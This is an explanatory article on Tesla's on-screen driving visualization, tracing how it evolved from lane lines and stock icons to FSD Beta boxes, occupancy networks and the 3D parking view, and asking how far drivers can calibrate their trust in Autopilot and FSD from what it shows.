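# Tesla's on-screen driving visualization and what owners infer from it about Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

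## What the display shows and what calibrated trust means

Tesla's driving visualization is a live drawing of the car and its surroundings on a screen inside the car. It shows the road, lane lines and other road users around an image of the owner's vehicle. Tesla's *Model 3 Owner's Manual* (2026) describes it as a real-time picture of the road "as detected by the Self-Driving components", which are mainly cameras and the software that interprets their images. The display accompanies two driver assistance packages. Autopilot maintains the car's speed, following distance and lane position, while Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, attempts whole trips, including on city streets. Both require the driver to watch the road. In 2015, the display showed little more than lane lines and vehicle icons. According to Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*, early-access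 owners began to receive Reality View, which recreates the street around the car in real time, in November 2026. Many owners treat the drawing, old or new, as a view of what the car perceives.

Suppose the owner of a Model 3 is supervising FSD on a residential street at 40 km/h. About 25 metres ahead, a man stands at the edge of the pavement between two parked vans, looking at his phone. The driver sees him. The screen shows both vans, the kerb and a cyclist farther on, but not the man. The car will cover the 25 metres in a little over two seconds, and the driver has perhaps half that time to decide whether to brake or let the car continue.

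The empty patch on the screen has several possible explanations. The software may have failed to detect the man, in which case the car will probably not slow down if he steps out. It may have detected something there without enough certainty to draw it, and still be steering the car around it. Or the part of the software that steers and brakes may be using camera data that the drawing leaves out. Tesla cautions in the *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* chapter of the Model S manual that the drawing "may not be a holistic representation" of what FSD takes into account, and that FSD uses camera data which the drawing may not show.

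A pedestrian's appearance on the display does not establish that the car will respond safely. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* warns that the system may not always detect or appropriately react to pedestrians. These are separate failures, since a car can detect a person and still pass too close.

The car sometimes detects a hazard before the driver does. According to Nedelea, Sawyer Merritt, who tried FSD v15 for about 25 minutes, reported that the car braked in a parking lot for someone running across its path before Merritt had seen the person. One incident is thin evidence about the system, but it helps explain why a driver might hesitate to overrule the car even when a pedestrian is in plain view.

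### Where the display sits

The Model 3 and Model Y have a single touchscreen in the middle of the dashboard, and the drawing occupies the part nearest the driver. The driver can drag that panel wider to see more detail, including road markings, traffic lights and objects such as bins and poles. With FSD, the drawing can fill the whole screen. A bin may therefore be missing from the drawing only because the panel is narrow.

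In the Model S, the drawing appears on the instrument cluster, the screen behind the steering wheel. The Model X version of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* puts it in the same place. Drivers have to look down from the road briefly to see the cluster, and down and to the side to see the centre screen. While FSD is on, a cabin camera tracks the driver's attention and triggers a warning after repeated looks away.

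In the Model 3 manual, Tesla tells drivers never to rely on the touchscreen to determine whether a vehicle is present, for example in the blind spot, because the visualization may omit some vehicles. For automatic lane changes, Tesla tells them to "always pay attention to the touchscreen", because warnings appear there when the system lacks the data to finish the manoeuvre. Drivers can follow both instructions by reading the screen's messages and ignoring its picture of traffic. But the messages and the picture share one panel, so drivers who look for messages will also see the picture.

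### What Level 2 leaves to the driver

Autopilot and FSD are both Level 2 systems on the scale used by SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Level 2 is "partial driving automation". A Level 2 system steers and controls speed continuously, but the driver is still responsible for object and event detection and response, which means noticing whatever matters on the road and acting on it in time. In slides on the difference between Levels 2 and 3, SAE International includes supervising the automation in that work.

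The driver who has seen the man between the vans must therefore respond if the car does not, whatever the screen shows. The display can inform only the driver's guess about how well the car is doing its part of the driving.

The driver's job differs between Autopilot and FSD. Tesla designed Autosteer, the steering half of Autopilot, for highways with a centre divider, clear lane markings and no cross-traffic, and requires hands on the wheel throughout. FSD turns at junctions, stops for lights and changes lanes without the driver's confirmation. The 2026 European manual allows hands-free driving with FSD as long as the driver watches the road and keeps both hands empty. A driver who ignores a series of warnings loses the feature for the rest of the trip, and five such "strikeouts" suspend both Autosteer and FSD for a week. With FSD, a driver may go many minutes without touching the wheel or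 pedals but must still be able to act within a second or two.

Tesla warned the first users of FSD Beta, as the system was called until 2024, that it "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a study based on 103 interviews with Tesla drivers, quotes the email containing this warning. Someone who waits until a mistake is obvious may have no time left to correct it, so supervising the system involves some prediction. Tesla's guidance on this is also awkward, because it tells drivers never to "make assumptions and predict" where FSD will stop or continue through an intersection, but elsewhere asks them to stay alert so that they can anticipate the need for corrective action as early as possible. A driver can anticipate danger from the road alone, but in practice it is hard to use a system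 for months without forming expectations of it, and the display is the most obvious thing to base them on.

### Perception, planning and control

The car's share of the work can be divided into three stages. Perception turns camera images into information about the surroundings, such as that a person is standing still 25 metres ahead, just off the right edge of the lane. Planning uses that information to select a path and a speed for the next few seconds. Control converts the plan into steering angle, motor torque and brake pressure.

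Each stage can fail while the others work. The software may miss the man, which is a perception failure. It may place him correctly but choose a path that assumes he will stay where he is, which is a planning failure if he steps out. Or it may plan a stop that the brakes cannot achieve on a wet road. Recent versions of FSD use an end-to-end model, a neural network trained to turn camera images into driving commands without hand-written rules in between. The stages therefore no longer match separate programs, but they are still useful for describing what went wrong.

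The drawing is a separate output made from some of the information in the car's computer, and its parts relate to different stages. The table takes the meaning of each element from Tesla's manuals, but the stage in the last column is an inference from those descriptions. Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control, which appears in two rows, is an optional Autopilot feature that slows the car for lights and signs.

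| On the screen | Feature in use | Meaning, according to Tesla | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures of vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists | FSD | The software has detected these objects | Perception |
| Blue lane edges | Autosteer | The software has detected the lane markings | Perception |
| Highlighted object | FSD | FSD is currently adjusting its driving to this object | Planning |
| Red vehicle in the next lane | Automatic lane change | The car will hold off the lane change until it is safe | Perception and planning |
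| Bold or faded traffic light | Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control | The car responds to bold lights and ignores faded ones | Planning |
| Red line across the road | Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control | The car will stop here unless the driver confirms that it should proceed | Planning |
| Blue line ahead of the car | FSD (Model X manual) | The car's driving path | Planning |

A plain figure of a pedestrian shows only that the car has detected someone, while a highlighted one also shows that the car is responding to that person. Drivers who assume the car will slow down for every figure on the display are mistaking detection for a planned response.

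### Trust, reliance and calibration

Long before cars could steer themselves, researchers studied how people use imperfect automation in aircraft, ships and factories, and their terms also apply to Tesla drivers. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives a widely used definition of trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach a goal when they are uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, which for a Tesla driver means leaving a task to the car or taking it over.

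Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. Lee and See list workload, self-confidence and lack of time among the other influences. A tired driver may leave FSD on despite doubting it, and a driver who trusts it may still brake to reassure a nervous passenger. A driver's answers to a questionnaire about trust are therefore weak evidence of what that driver will do at a junction.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the usual names for two ways that reliance on automation goes wrong, neither of which requires bad intent. Misuse is over-reliance, which can show up as a failure to monitor the machine. In a Tesla, this means leaving the car to handle something that it will get wrong. Disuse is neglecting or under-using automation, as when a driver takes over something that the car would have handled.

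Parasuraman and Riley describe false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and say they often arise because designers overlook how rare the dangerous condition is. The same problem applies to an owner who treats every pedestrian missing from the display as an alarm. If the car copes with nearly all pedestrians, whether or not it draws them, most of the owner's interventions will turn out to have been unnecessary. They are still worth making, because an unnecessary touch on the brake usually causes only slight discomfort, while failing to brake when it is necessary can kill someone.

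Trust is appropriate when it matches what the automation can do, and Lee and See call this match calibration. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability, and distrust falls short of it. They add two properties that are important for driving. Resolution is how well trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows capability from moment to moment, including changes caused by the situation, rather than just its long-term trend.

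Trust that matches a car's average success rate can still be too high in some conditions. Suppose a car passes through 100 junctions. It handles all 90 that it meets in good light but only 8 of the 10 where the sun is low and straight ahead, so its overall success rate is 98 per cent. A driver who expects 98 per cent at every junction is right on average but trusts the car far too much in the glare, where both failures occur. Suppose also that a driver can watch closely at only ten junctions. A driver who chooses them at random has a one in ten chance of watching closely at any given failure. A driver who knows about the glare would choose the ten junctions with glare and be watching closely at both failures.

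Fully calibrated trust therefore has to match the system overall and also rise and fall with the situation. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes calibrated trust as corresponding exactly to a system's capabilities and actual performance, and treats the absence of both misuse and disuse as its behavioural sign. It is hard to recognise from outside, however, because drivers with blind trust and drivers with well-judged trust may behave identically on an easy road, where nothing happens to reveal the difference.

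Drivers can adjust their trust using three kinds of information that Lee and See distinguish: performance (what the automation does and has done before), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). Months of uneventful commuting provide information about performance, and the rule that Autosteer belongs on divided highways provides information about purpose. The display appeals to a supervising driver because it seems to offer process information live, in a form that needs no engineering knowledge. Experience can establish that FSD usually yields to pedestrians, but only information that changes with the scene could warn the driver that FSD is about to fail with a particular pedestrian, such as a man between two vans.

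The central question is whether the display helps a driver tell when the car will cope and when it will not. To do that, the drawing would have to look different before a failure, in a way that the driver could notice at a glance and could not learn as easily by looking at the road. Low sun, for example, is already visible through the windscreen. If the drawing looks just as complete before a failure as before a success, it may still make drivers trust the car more, including at the junctions where it fails.

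## Lane lines, vehicle icons and traffic signs, 2015 to 2020

Under the method Tesla adopted in 2015, software reduced each vehicle or person near the car to a type, a position and a direction, and a graphics program placed a ready-made 3D model there. The model looked equally tidy whether the detection was certain or close to a guess. The display therefore left out most of the uncertainty and errors that a driver would need to see to anticipate a mistake from it.

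According to TMTPost's *四大工程秘密* ("Four engineering secrets", 2026), a Chinese article about Reality View, nearly the whole industry used this arrangement for about a decade. The driving computer sent boxes, object types and lane lines to the chip behind the cabin screen, which passed them to a video-game-style 3D engine that assembled the scene from preset models. Tesla's engine was Godot, which is free and open source. Carscoops reported the same in 2025, citing GreenTheOnly, a hacker who has long examined the software in Tesla's cars. The 2015 cluster may have used a different engine, but the work was divided in the same way.

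### From camera image to icon

Suppose a white delivery van is 40 metres ahead with its back doors open. The steps below are standard in robotics, though Tesla's code may differ in detail, and the numbers are invented.

The first step is detection, in which a neural network trained on labelled images searches each camera frame for the types of object it has learned. It outputs a box around each object it finds, with a score for each type. For the van, the scores might be 0.55 for "truck", 0.35 for "car" and 0.10 for everything else. Cars of this period also had a forward radar, which measures distance and closing speed directly. Tesla later stopped using it, as Tesla Oracle's *Tesla Vision renders cargo train bogies as semi-trucks on the center display* notes. Detection discards anything the labels don't cover, so if there is no label for an open door, no later step can show one.

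The software then has to place the van on the road. A camera image gives the van's direction but not its distance, so the software infers the distance from clues such as the van's apparent size and the point where its tyres meet the road, or takes it from the radar. An error of 10 per cent at 40 metres is 4 metres, almost the length of a car. The screen shows the van at one exact spot and doesn't indicate the possible error.

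Tracking links detections over time. If the software predicts that the van will be 39 metres away in the next frame and finds a similar box at 39.3 metres, it treats that box as the same van. The resulting track gives the van's speed and a steadier estimate of its type and heading. It also hides disagreement between frames. If the software classifies the van as a car in three frames out of ten, it may still label the track "truck" throughout, and the driver never learns about those three frames.

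The graphics engine receives only a summary of each object, such as a truck 40 metres ahead, half a lane to the right and facing away, and draws a stock truck in that position. The owners' site Not a Tesla App guessed in *Tesla to Update FSD Visualizations* that the display shows whichever type has the highest probability at that moment. If so, it draws a van the same way whether the probability is 0.55 or 0.99.

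Similarly, many small detections of lane paint become one smooth line, which can look as crisp for worn paint as for fresh paint.

Pictures that GreenTheOnly posted on 7 December 2019 are direct evidence that the models were stock items. They show 3D models, including a traffic light, that were already in Tesla's software before any owner saw them on the road. Electrek, a news site about electric cars, correctly expected Tesla to add them to the display. For years the models also had fixed sizes. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla adds dynamic vehicle length visualizations in FSD Beta* calls them "one size fits all", so a short bus appeared as a full-length one. Cristovao's *All Tesla FSD Visualizations and What They Mean* (2022) explains that this changed with FSD Beta 10.10.2, which stretched or shrank each model to match the dimensions the software had calculated.

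The display can show the wrong icon for a real object for two reasons. The detector may have no category for the object, in which case the rest of the software may also be working with the wrong type. Or the detector may identify the object correctly while the graphics engine has no model for it. Cristovao gives an example of the second from 2022, when the car could already detect emergency vehicles but the display could not show them. Similarly, the display drew every traffic light with three lamps, however many the real one had. The driver cannot tell from the screen which problem has occurred.

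### Vehicles on the display, 2015 to 2019

In January 2015, before Tesla's display showed any traffic, version 6.1 of the Model S software introduced cruise control that adjusts to the car ahead. According to the release notes, which owners collected in Tesla Motors Club's *Model S software/firmware changelog* (2016), a CRUISE badge in the speedometer was blue while the system was tracking a car and grey while it was not. The badge conveyed very little, but it showed drivers directly what the car was about to do. When it was grey, the Model S would hold its set speed as if the road ahead were empty.

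Version 7.0 brought Autosteer and the first driving visualization in October 2015. Carsales' *New software update for Tesla Model S* (2015) describes a virtual representation of the road on the instrument panel, with curved lines spreading from the car's icon when another vehicle came dangerously close to its side. In Corbin's Treehouse's *Tesla OS 7 has serious usability problems* (2015), one owner explained that the lane lines went from light grey to white when the car had enough information for Autosteer, then turned blue once it was steering. The owner wanted the old panel back, saying the most important information had become hard to find.

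Even the blue lane does not prove that the car has detected lane markings. A later Model S manual chapter, *Instrument Panel*, explains that when Autosteer cannot detect markings, it determines the lane from the vehicle ahead. A driver following a lorry through roadworks may therefore see a blue lane where the road has no usable lines.

In its launch text for the first display, which Electric Cars Report (2015) reproduced, Tesla promised drivers "intuitive access to the information your car is using to inform its actions". Many owners still believe something close to this, although Tesla now warns that the display may be incomplete. The claim was easier to defend in 2015, because the car's main tasks were to stay between two lane lines and behind another vehicle, and the display showed the lines and the vehicle.

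In January 2016, Tesla updated the panel to show several vehicles around the front of the car, with separate icons for cars, trucks and motorcycles (*Model S Software Release Notes v7.1*, 2016).

The next large change came with version 9 in October 2018. In its announcement, posted on Tesla Motors Club (2018), Tesla said that all eight external cameras were now active and provided a 360-degree on-screen visualization of surrounding vehicles. Version 9 also added the side and rear cameras to blind spot monitoring, which had previously relied on ultrasonic sensors alone. These sensors detect nearby objects by the echo of a sound pulse.

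Version 9 also turned the lane line red if the driver signalled and the software detected a vehicle or obstacle in the target lane, according to the release notes in Electrek (2018). CleanTechnica's *Tesla Improves Visibility & Safety With Autopilot's New Full 360 Degree View* reports that with Autopilot on, the car also would not change lanes. The red line was more useful to a supervising driver than another grey car would have been, because it showed that the car had detected an obstruction and changed its plan.

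CleanTechnica also reports that the version before 9 drew motorcycles as cars that glitched in and out of view, although Tesla had announced a motorcycle graphic almost three years earlier. The likely reason is a hardware change in cars built from about October 2016, which used Tesla's own vision software instead of a system from the supplier Mobileye. Tesla had to develop its detectors again, so an icon that worked in an older car could be missing from a newer one.

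Version 10 followed in September 2019. Teslarati's *Tesla is able to display Semi-trucks, buses on screen* reported that the display now distinguished buses from articulated lorries and kept drawing an oncoming vehicle until it had passed. Owners could also rotate the view around their car. Teslarati suggested that the bus icon might help drivers yield to people getting off. However, drivers should be able to recognise a bus in daylight without the icon, and at night the icon does not show that the software has detected passengers stepping out from behind the bus.

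### The traffic lights that would not stop the car

In December 2019, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, promised owners a "Full Self-Driving sneak preview" as part of a holiday update. Electrek found that the preview consisted of additions to the on-screen visualization. Drivers who turned on a setting called Full Self-Driving Visualization Preview could see traffic lights, stop signs and some road markings. The preview required Hardware 3, the driving computer that Tesla had begun installing that year, according to Not Tesla App's *Update 2020.12.6*.

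Tesla warned in its release note that the drawn lights and signs were no substitute for an attentive driver and "will not stop the car". Autopilot did not respond to traffic lights at that time. With Autosteer on, the car could draw a red light correctly on the screen and still drive through it unless the driver braked. The software detected the light, but its planning did not use it to choose a speed.

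This was risky because the display showed red lights, which Autopilot would ignore, in the same style as vehicles, which it would slow down for. A driver who had learned on motorways that the car responds to what it displays would have wrongly expected it to stop at a red light. The written warning addressed this mistake, but the image did nothing to prevent it.

Some Teslas in the United States had a partial safeguard, a separate Stop Light and Stop Sign Warning. According to a Model S manual that also covers the preview, the car sounded a chime and showed a message if Autosteer was on and the driver seemed likely to run a red light or stop sign, but the driver still had to brake.

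Tesla drew traffic lights on the screen before its cars could respond to them. Electrek described the visualizations as a way to build confidence in Tesla's driver assistance. It argued that an accurate drawing is evidence of accurate detection, but added that the car might still not act appropriately. A photograph taken by an owner in Reno, Nevada, in early 2020 gives this argument some support. It shows a Model 3's screen displaying three cones, a temporary stop sign and the person holding it, all of which were really there. Even a perfect drawing would have justified confidence only in the car's ability to detect such objects, however, and Electrek acknowledged in its report on the photograph that the new objects had not always been accurate.

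The car began to act on the signals in 2020. Electrek reported on a video in which a Model 3 running early-access software stopped by itself at a red light. Tesla released the feature more widely in April as Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control, which slowed the car for every light it detected, including green ones. According to the release notes in Teslarati, the car would notify the driver that it was slowing, then stop at a red line on the visualization. To continue, the driver had to push the gear selector down or briefly press the accelerator, according to Teslascope's *Release Notes*.

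Unlike the preview, the red line showed the car's predicted behaviour, which drivers could check before the junction. If no line appeared as the car approached a red light, the driver had a reason to brake early. But the missing line helped only drivers who already knew that a signal or sign was ahead. The Drive's *Newest Tesla Autopilot Update Makes the Car Stop at Green Lights* describes a demonstration in which the car braked for no reason under an overpass and failed to recognise a stop sign where two junctions were close together. A driver relying on the screen to show that stop sign could have driven through it.

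Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control also gave the same icon different meanings in different cars. With the feature on, the car would stop for a drawn light, but with only the preview on, it would not. Tesla's notes for update 2020.12.6, which introduced the feature, still included a warning that the drawn signs would not stop the car, which was correct for cars with only the preview on. Tesla also had to adapt the feature to each country's traffic rules, so owners outside the first markets waited longer for the car to act. Later in 2020, update 2020.36 added speed limit signs to the drawing, and Teslarati expected the improved recognition to help Autopilot adjust its speed.

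### A horse-drawn carriage near Zurich

A well-known video shows the icon method failing on an object it could not represent. The driver of a Model Y got stuck behind a horse-drawn carriage outside Zurich and filmed the screen. According to a news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, the display showed the carriage as a car, then as a person, a person walking behind a car, a person walking behind a truck, and a truck alone. At one point the truck spun round as if about to hit the Tesla head-on. The video circulated in August 2022, judging by the date of the OECD's *Tesla FSD AI Misclassifies Horse-Drawn Carriage as Truck During Test Drive* (2022), but the display still used the same method as the earlier versions.

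The software's internal data for that drive is not public, so this explanation is a reconstruction. If the detector had no category for carriages, it had to divide its scores among the types it had. From behind, a carriage is a tall box on wheels, like a truck, but it is much smaller than most trucks and people sit upright in it. Suppose one frame gave 0.40 for truck, 0.35 for car and 0.25 for pedestrian. A slight change of angle or light could then give a different type the highest score, and the icon would change. When a person appeared behind a vehicle, the detector had probably split the carriage into two objects.

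The spinning truck suggests that the software was also unsure which way the vehicle was facing. A vehicle's motion normally shows this, but at a horse's pace there is little motion to measure in a fraction of a second. The software then has to rely on appearance, and the back of a plain box looks much like the front. When its estimate switches between the two directions, the stock truck icon turns 180 degrees.

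Finally, the graphics engine could only display models in its library. Cristovao's list of the vehicles that FSD Beta could draw in September 2022 has seven entries: motorcycles, sedans, minivans and SUVs, pickups, small trucks, tractor-trailers and buses. The list has no carriage or horse, so even if a detector had recognised both, the screen would have needed to show a substitute.

The driver could still learn from this display that something was in the lane ahead and that the software could not classify it consistently. Such instability is one of the few ways icons could show the driver that the software was uncertain. A steady icon gives no such clue when it is wrong, as with the construction barrels, and sometimes mailboxes, that Cristovao notes appeared as traffic cones. A driver who glanced at a motionless cone on the screen would have had no reason to question it.

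Adding models and adjusting their sizes did not fix the problem. Jalopnik's *Tesla Autopilot Duped Into Thinking Trains Are Actually Big Cars* describes a Model Y that drew a passing train as a lorry followed by a row of stretched and squashed cars, and mentions similar videos going back to 2023. Scalable models probably made this train look stranger, since the engine could now stretch a car to the length of a railway carriage. Trailers were still a problem in 2025, when Cybertruck's lead engineer, Wes Morrill, wrote that recognising them was a higher priority for Tesla than adding a Cybertruck icon. Not a Tesla App reported that a Cybertruck with a trailer attached had been showing a semi-truck pressed against its own rear.

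### What remains in cars without Reality View

Most of this display is still in use. Reality View runs on Hardware 4, the successor to Hardware 3, and went first to owners in North America. Teslarati reported in 2026 that Hardware 3 cars had been on FSD version 12.6 for more than a year and that Tesla planned a reduced "V14-lite" for them. Owners of those cars, and of newer cars still waiting for Reality View, continue to see icons.

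In the oldest cars, the visualization is still close to its original form. The edition of Tesla's *Instrument Panel* for Model S cars built between 2012 and 2020 describes a real-time visualization that zooms in and out to show a vehicle in the blind spot. The current Model S chapter on *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* also still describes the red stop line from 2020.

GreenTheOnly found in 2025 that Tesla had begun shipping a visualization based on Unreal Engine, a more elaborate game engine, to certain Model S and Model X cars. It can add reflections and smoother movement, but it cannot show the confidence scores, distance margins or object types that the software still discards before drawing begins.

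## Uncertain edges, occupied space and the planned path in FSD Beta

Tesla gave FSD Beta to a small group of owners in October 2020, with a display far rougher than the icons in other Teslas. *First look at Tesla's Beta FSD Shows Surprising Poise* (Fosse, 2020) describes the testers' first pictures, in which red lines ran along the sides of the road, purple lines seemed to mark oncoming lanes, and green, blue and purple boxes represented cars. Fosse expected it to take some time to work out what everything meant. *Tesla FSD Beta V9 Visualization Is a 'true mind’s eye'* (Fox, 2021) also mentions cubes and dots, and says drivers felt as if they were in a developer mode, which could be exciting but also make them anxious. According to Teslarati, one early tester said the screen "basically looked like you were seeing what the computer sees".

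The tester was partly right. A box can take whatever length, width and heading the software calculates, so an uncertain estimate can make it stretch or twist from one moment to the next. A fixed-size icon hides much of this variation. The dots probably had a similar cause. Tesla's lane network at the time marked each lane it detected with many separate points, which would have scattered into a ragged edge where its estimates were uncertain.

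Even so, owners did not have the engineers' view. In December 2020, the hacker GreenTheOnly activated a hidden "augmented reality view" in the software, Futurism reported. It included probabilities, such as a 31 per cent chance that the car was indoors. Tesla's software could therefore already show such numbers, but the owners' display left them out.

### Musk's promise of a "mind's eye"

Musk then said that a new rendering would better represent what the neural networks see, according to Not a Tesla App. The site regarded the boxes and outlines as mainly a debugging aid. Electrek's *Elon Musk hypes Tesla Full Self-Driving Beta driving visualizations with new update* quotes a 2021 post in which Musk wrote that the coming Beta 9 would display the "actual probability distribution of objects".

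A probability distribution lists the possible values of something and how likely each one is. For a pedestrian, it might give a 70 per cent chance of being on the pavement and a 30 per cent chance of already being in the road. A display could draw this as a solid figure with a fainter one beside it, or as a blur that shrinks as the estimate becomes more certain. Either would show drivers how certain the estimate is, which the icon method leaves out.

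Electrek instead took Musk's statement to mean that cars, lines and pedestrians would stop jumping around, and Fox expected a smoother picture without information that drivers don't need. But if Tesla smoothed out the jumps without showing uncertainty in another way, drivers would have less evidence of that uncertainty than before.

Beta 9 reached testers on 10 July 2021, with a view that Musk called "mind of car". Nedelea (2021), in *Check Out Tesla FSD V9 And Its New ‘Mind Of Car’ Feature*, found it clearer, more detailed and more stable than the old one. The release note that Nedelea quotes describes an expanded visualization with "additional surrounding information" and explains where the speed and Autopilot symbols have moved, but does not mention probabilities. Fox (2021), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving FSD Beta Update 2020.48.35.1 Improves Driving Visualization*, had reported much of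 the same wording in an update about six months earlier.

Drive Tesla Canada was more positive, writing that the clarity and thickness of the lines showed drivers how much of the surroundings the car understood. The lines may well have varied with the software's confidence, but none of the many colours and symbols explained in Cristovao's detailed September 2022 guide to the display stands for confidence. A driver who saw a thin line could not tell whether it meant 60 or 90 per cent confidence or was just a graphic style. Despite Musk's promise, drivers therefore could not use the display to judge how certain the software was.

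In FSD Beta 9, the driving also improved less than the display. According to Jalopnik's *Videos Showing Off Tesla's New FSD Beta 9 Are Out*, the new display distinguished between cars, SUVs, pickups and people on scooters or bikes, and showed other cars' brake lights. Testers liked these changes but mostly saw no notable improvement in the driving. In one San Francisco video, the car scraped through an overgrown bush and nearly steered into a parked car. Owners who judged Beta 9 by its display would have raised their trust more than the driving justified.

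### One lane or two

The next big change to the display came with FSD Beta 10.11 in March 2022. Earlier versions represented lanes as "dense rasters", or a "bag of points", according to the release notes in Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Beta 10.11 Release Notes Now Available* (2022). The new network predicted lanes as connected lines, one point at a time, much as a language model predicts one word at a time. Lanes became smooth shapes that the display could colour in. Cristovao notes that it now filled the target lane with blue during a lane change.

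This design avoids blending possible road layouts, which is also why the lines look so certain. Elluswamy (2023), in *[CVPR'23 WAD] Keynote*, a talk by the head of Tesla's Autopilot software at a computer vision conference, gives the example of a road that has a 60 per cent chance of being one lane and a 40 per cent chance of being two. A network that blends the two possibilities produces a smear of about one and a half lanes, which is useless for steering, so Tesla's network outputs one of them instead. This is sensible for driving, but the lanes, like the icons, look just as crisp when the choice was close.

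Some of the lines may not come from what the cameras can currently see. FSD Beta 10.69, released in August 2022, combined camera data with coarse map data on the number of lanes and how they connect. Tesla North's *Tesla FSD Beta v10.69 Release Notes [LIST]* (2022) gives a 44 per cent lower error rate for lane layout and says the car could drive more smoothly before the lanes became visible. If the map is out of date after roadworks, the display could show a neat lane that no longer exists.

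The FSD Beta display became cleaner between 2020 and 2022 both because the software made fewer mistakes and because the screen showed fewer of them. Version 10.11, for example, improved the detection of pedestrians and cyclists by 44.9 per cent and greatly reduced false detections, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Beta 10.11 Release Notes Reveal Significant Improvements*.

### How an occupancy network works

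In July 2021, a Tesla owner drove through Seattle at night with Beta 9 and noticed that the concrete columns supporting the city's monorail were missing from the display. Jalopnik concluded that the system seemed to be blind to them. IEEE Spectrum's *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving* likewise mentioned owners' videos of cars "being blind to concrete pillars". The display alone could not show whether the system had detected the columns, but a detector that looks for a fixed list of object types can miss them, because a list of road users and traffic equipment might not include monorail columns.

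Tesla's answer was the occupancy network, which estimates which parts of the space around the car are filled, whatever fills them. Elluswamy (2022), in *[CVPR'22 WAD] Keynote*, introduced it to researchers in June 2022, and Tesla's engineers added details at the company's AI Day that September. It works in roughly five steps:

1. The software takes images from all eight cameras and corrects them for lens distortion and for small differences in how each car's cameras sit.
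2. A neural network extracts useful patterns from each image, such as edges, textures and parts of shapes.
3. For each position in the space around the car, the network combines the patterns from every camera that bear on that position. A van that is half in one camera's view and half in another's therefore produces a single result, with no need to stitch two together.
4. The network lines up these results with those from the previous moments, allowing for the car's own movement. This lets it measure motion and keep track of things that have briefly gone out of sight.
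5. It divides the space into small cells, called voxels, and gives each one a probability of being filled and an estimate of how its contents are moving, called occupancy flow.

The whole process took about 10 milliseconds on the car's computer, so it could run 100 times a second, while the cameras supplied only 36 images a second.

Without the motion estimate, or flow, the car would brake for every vehicle it followed. Suppose the car is travelling at 22 metres per second, about 80 km/h, and the cells 30 metres ahead are full. If they contain something stationary, the car will reach it in about 1.4 seconds and must brake hard or swerve. If they contain a van moving at 20 metres per second, the van will still be 26 metres ahead after two seconds.

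A type-based detector may miss a trailer that has overturned and is lying across the lane. It was trained on thousands of upright trailers, with their wheels at the bottom and their lights at the back, but this one presents a bare roof, or an underside with its wheels pointing sideways. The detector might give 0.25 for "truck", 0.10 for "car" and 0.65 for "no object". If it needs a score of 0.5 to report an object, it reports nothing. The occupancy network can detect the trailer without recognising it. If each cell is half a metre wide and the trailer is 6 metres long and 2.5 metres high, about 60 cells on the side facing the car should have a high probability of being filled, with no motion, which is enough for the car to stop.

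The trailer and its numbers are invented, but Elluswamy describes similar cases from Tesla's own tests. In one, a pickup truck looked like a fence. The network for moving objects identified it as a truck while it was moving, but stopped classifying it as a moving object after it had stood at a traffic light for several minutes. Tesla had originally intended the occupancy network only for static things such as walls and trees, so both networks could have missed the pickup. Tesla then extended the occupancy network to cover everything. In another case, a strange-looking vehicle crossed the Tesla's path. The moving-object network could not identify its type, but the occupancy network still detected a filled volume and its speed.

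The occupancy network also handles awkward shapes better than a detector that draws boxes. At AI Day, Tesla showed an articulated bus pulling out from the side of the road. A box detector would have to represent the bus with either one box that fits badly or two that wrongly suggest two vehicles. The occupancy network filled the cells along the curve of the bus and detected that the front was moving before the rear.

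Methods of this kind can also use weak evidence. *Implicit Occupancy Flow Fields for Perception and Prediction in Self Driving* (2023), a research paper from outside Tesla, points out that they need no minimum score for reporting an object. The path-planning software can therefore account for things that are probably not there. If some cells beside the lane have a 15 per cent chance of being filled, the car can move slightly away from them with little effect on the drive.

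This method also learns from examples, so it could still assign low probabilities to a pale trailer roof against a bright sky. And detecting that a space is filled is sometimes not enough. In his 2023 talk, Elluswamy gave the examples of smoke and paper flying across the road, which occupy space although a car can drive through them. Conversely, a system that detected only filled space would treat the man standing between two parked vans as a narrow, motionless obstacle beside the lane, much like a post. The car has to identify him as a person to allow for the chance that he will step out. Tesla therefore kept its object detectors and also had the occupancy network label its cells with categories such as kerb, car, pedestrian and debris.

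### How much of it owners saw

For most of this period, the car used occupancy to drive without showing it to the driver. Elluswamy began the explanation in 2022 with a customer's video from San Francisco and said that the handling of general obstacles was "actually not shown in the visualization". According to the release notes for 10.69, the car could now respond to slow-moving volumes of any shape, or "slow-moving UFOs", but Tesla North's transcript of the notes includes no item about showing them on the screen.

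A small part of this changed the following month. Cristovao reports that from version 10.69.2, the display used a pile of debris to represent objects the software could not identify. The pile did not match the real object's shape, so a mattress, a fallen branch and an overturned trailer could all look the same. It was still an improvement for a supervising driver, who could now see that the car had detected an obstacle it could not identify.

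It is unclear whether the debris pile came from the occupancy network. At AI Day, held after 10.69.2 had reached owners, a Tesla engineer said that the customers' visualization did not show the network and that the images on stage came from an internal tool. The pile may have come from the object detectors, or the engineer may not have counted one generic icon as showing the network. Either way, owners did not see the grid, its probabilities or its motion estimates.

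The 3D parking view, which arrived in December 2023, is the clearest case of occupancy appearing on screen. It shows the "proximity and shape" of nearby objects, along with barriers, vehicles and painted markings, according to the release note in Tessie's *Version 2023.44.30.6* (2023). Elluswamy confirmed, in remarks quoted by Notebookcheck, that it was an extension of the occupancy network with a much higher resolution. The car built its 3D models in real time instead of choosing from a library of stock models (Not Tesla App's *First Look at Tesla's New High Fidelity Park Assist [Video]*), so it could show the shape of a pillar in a car park.

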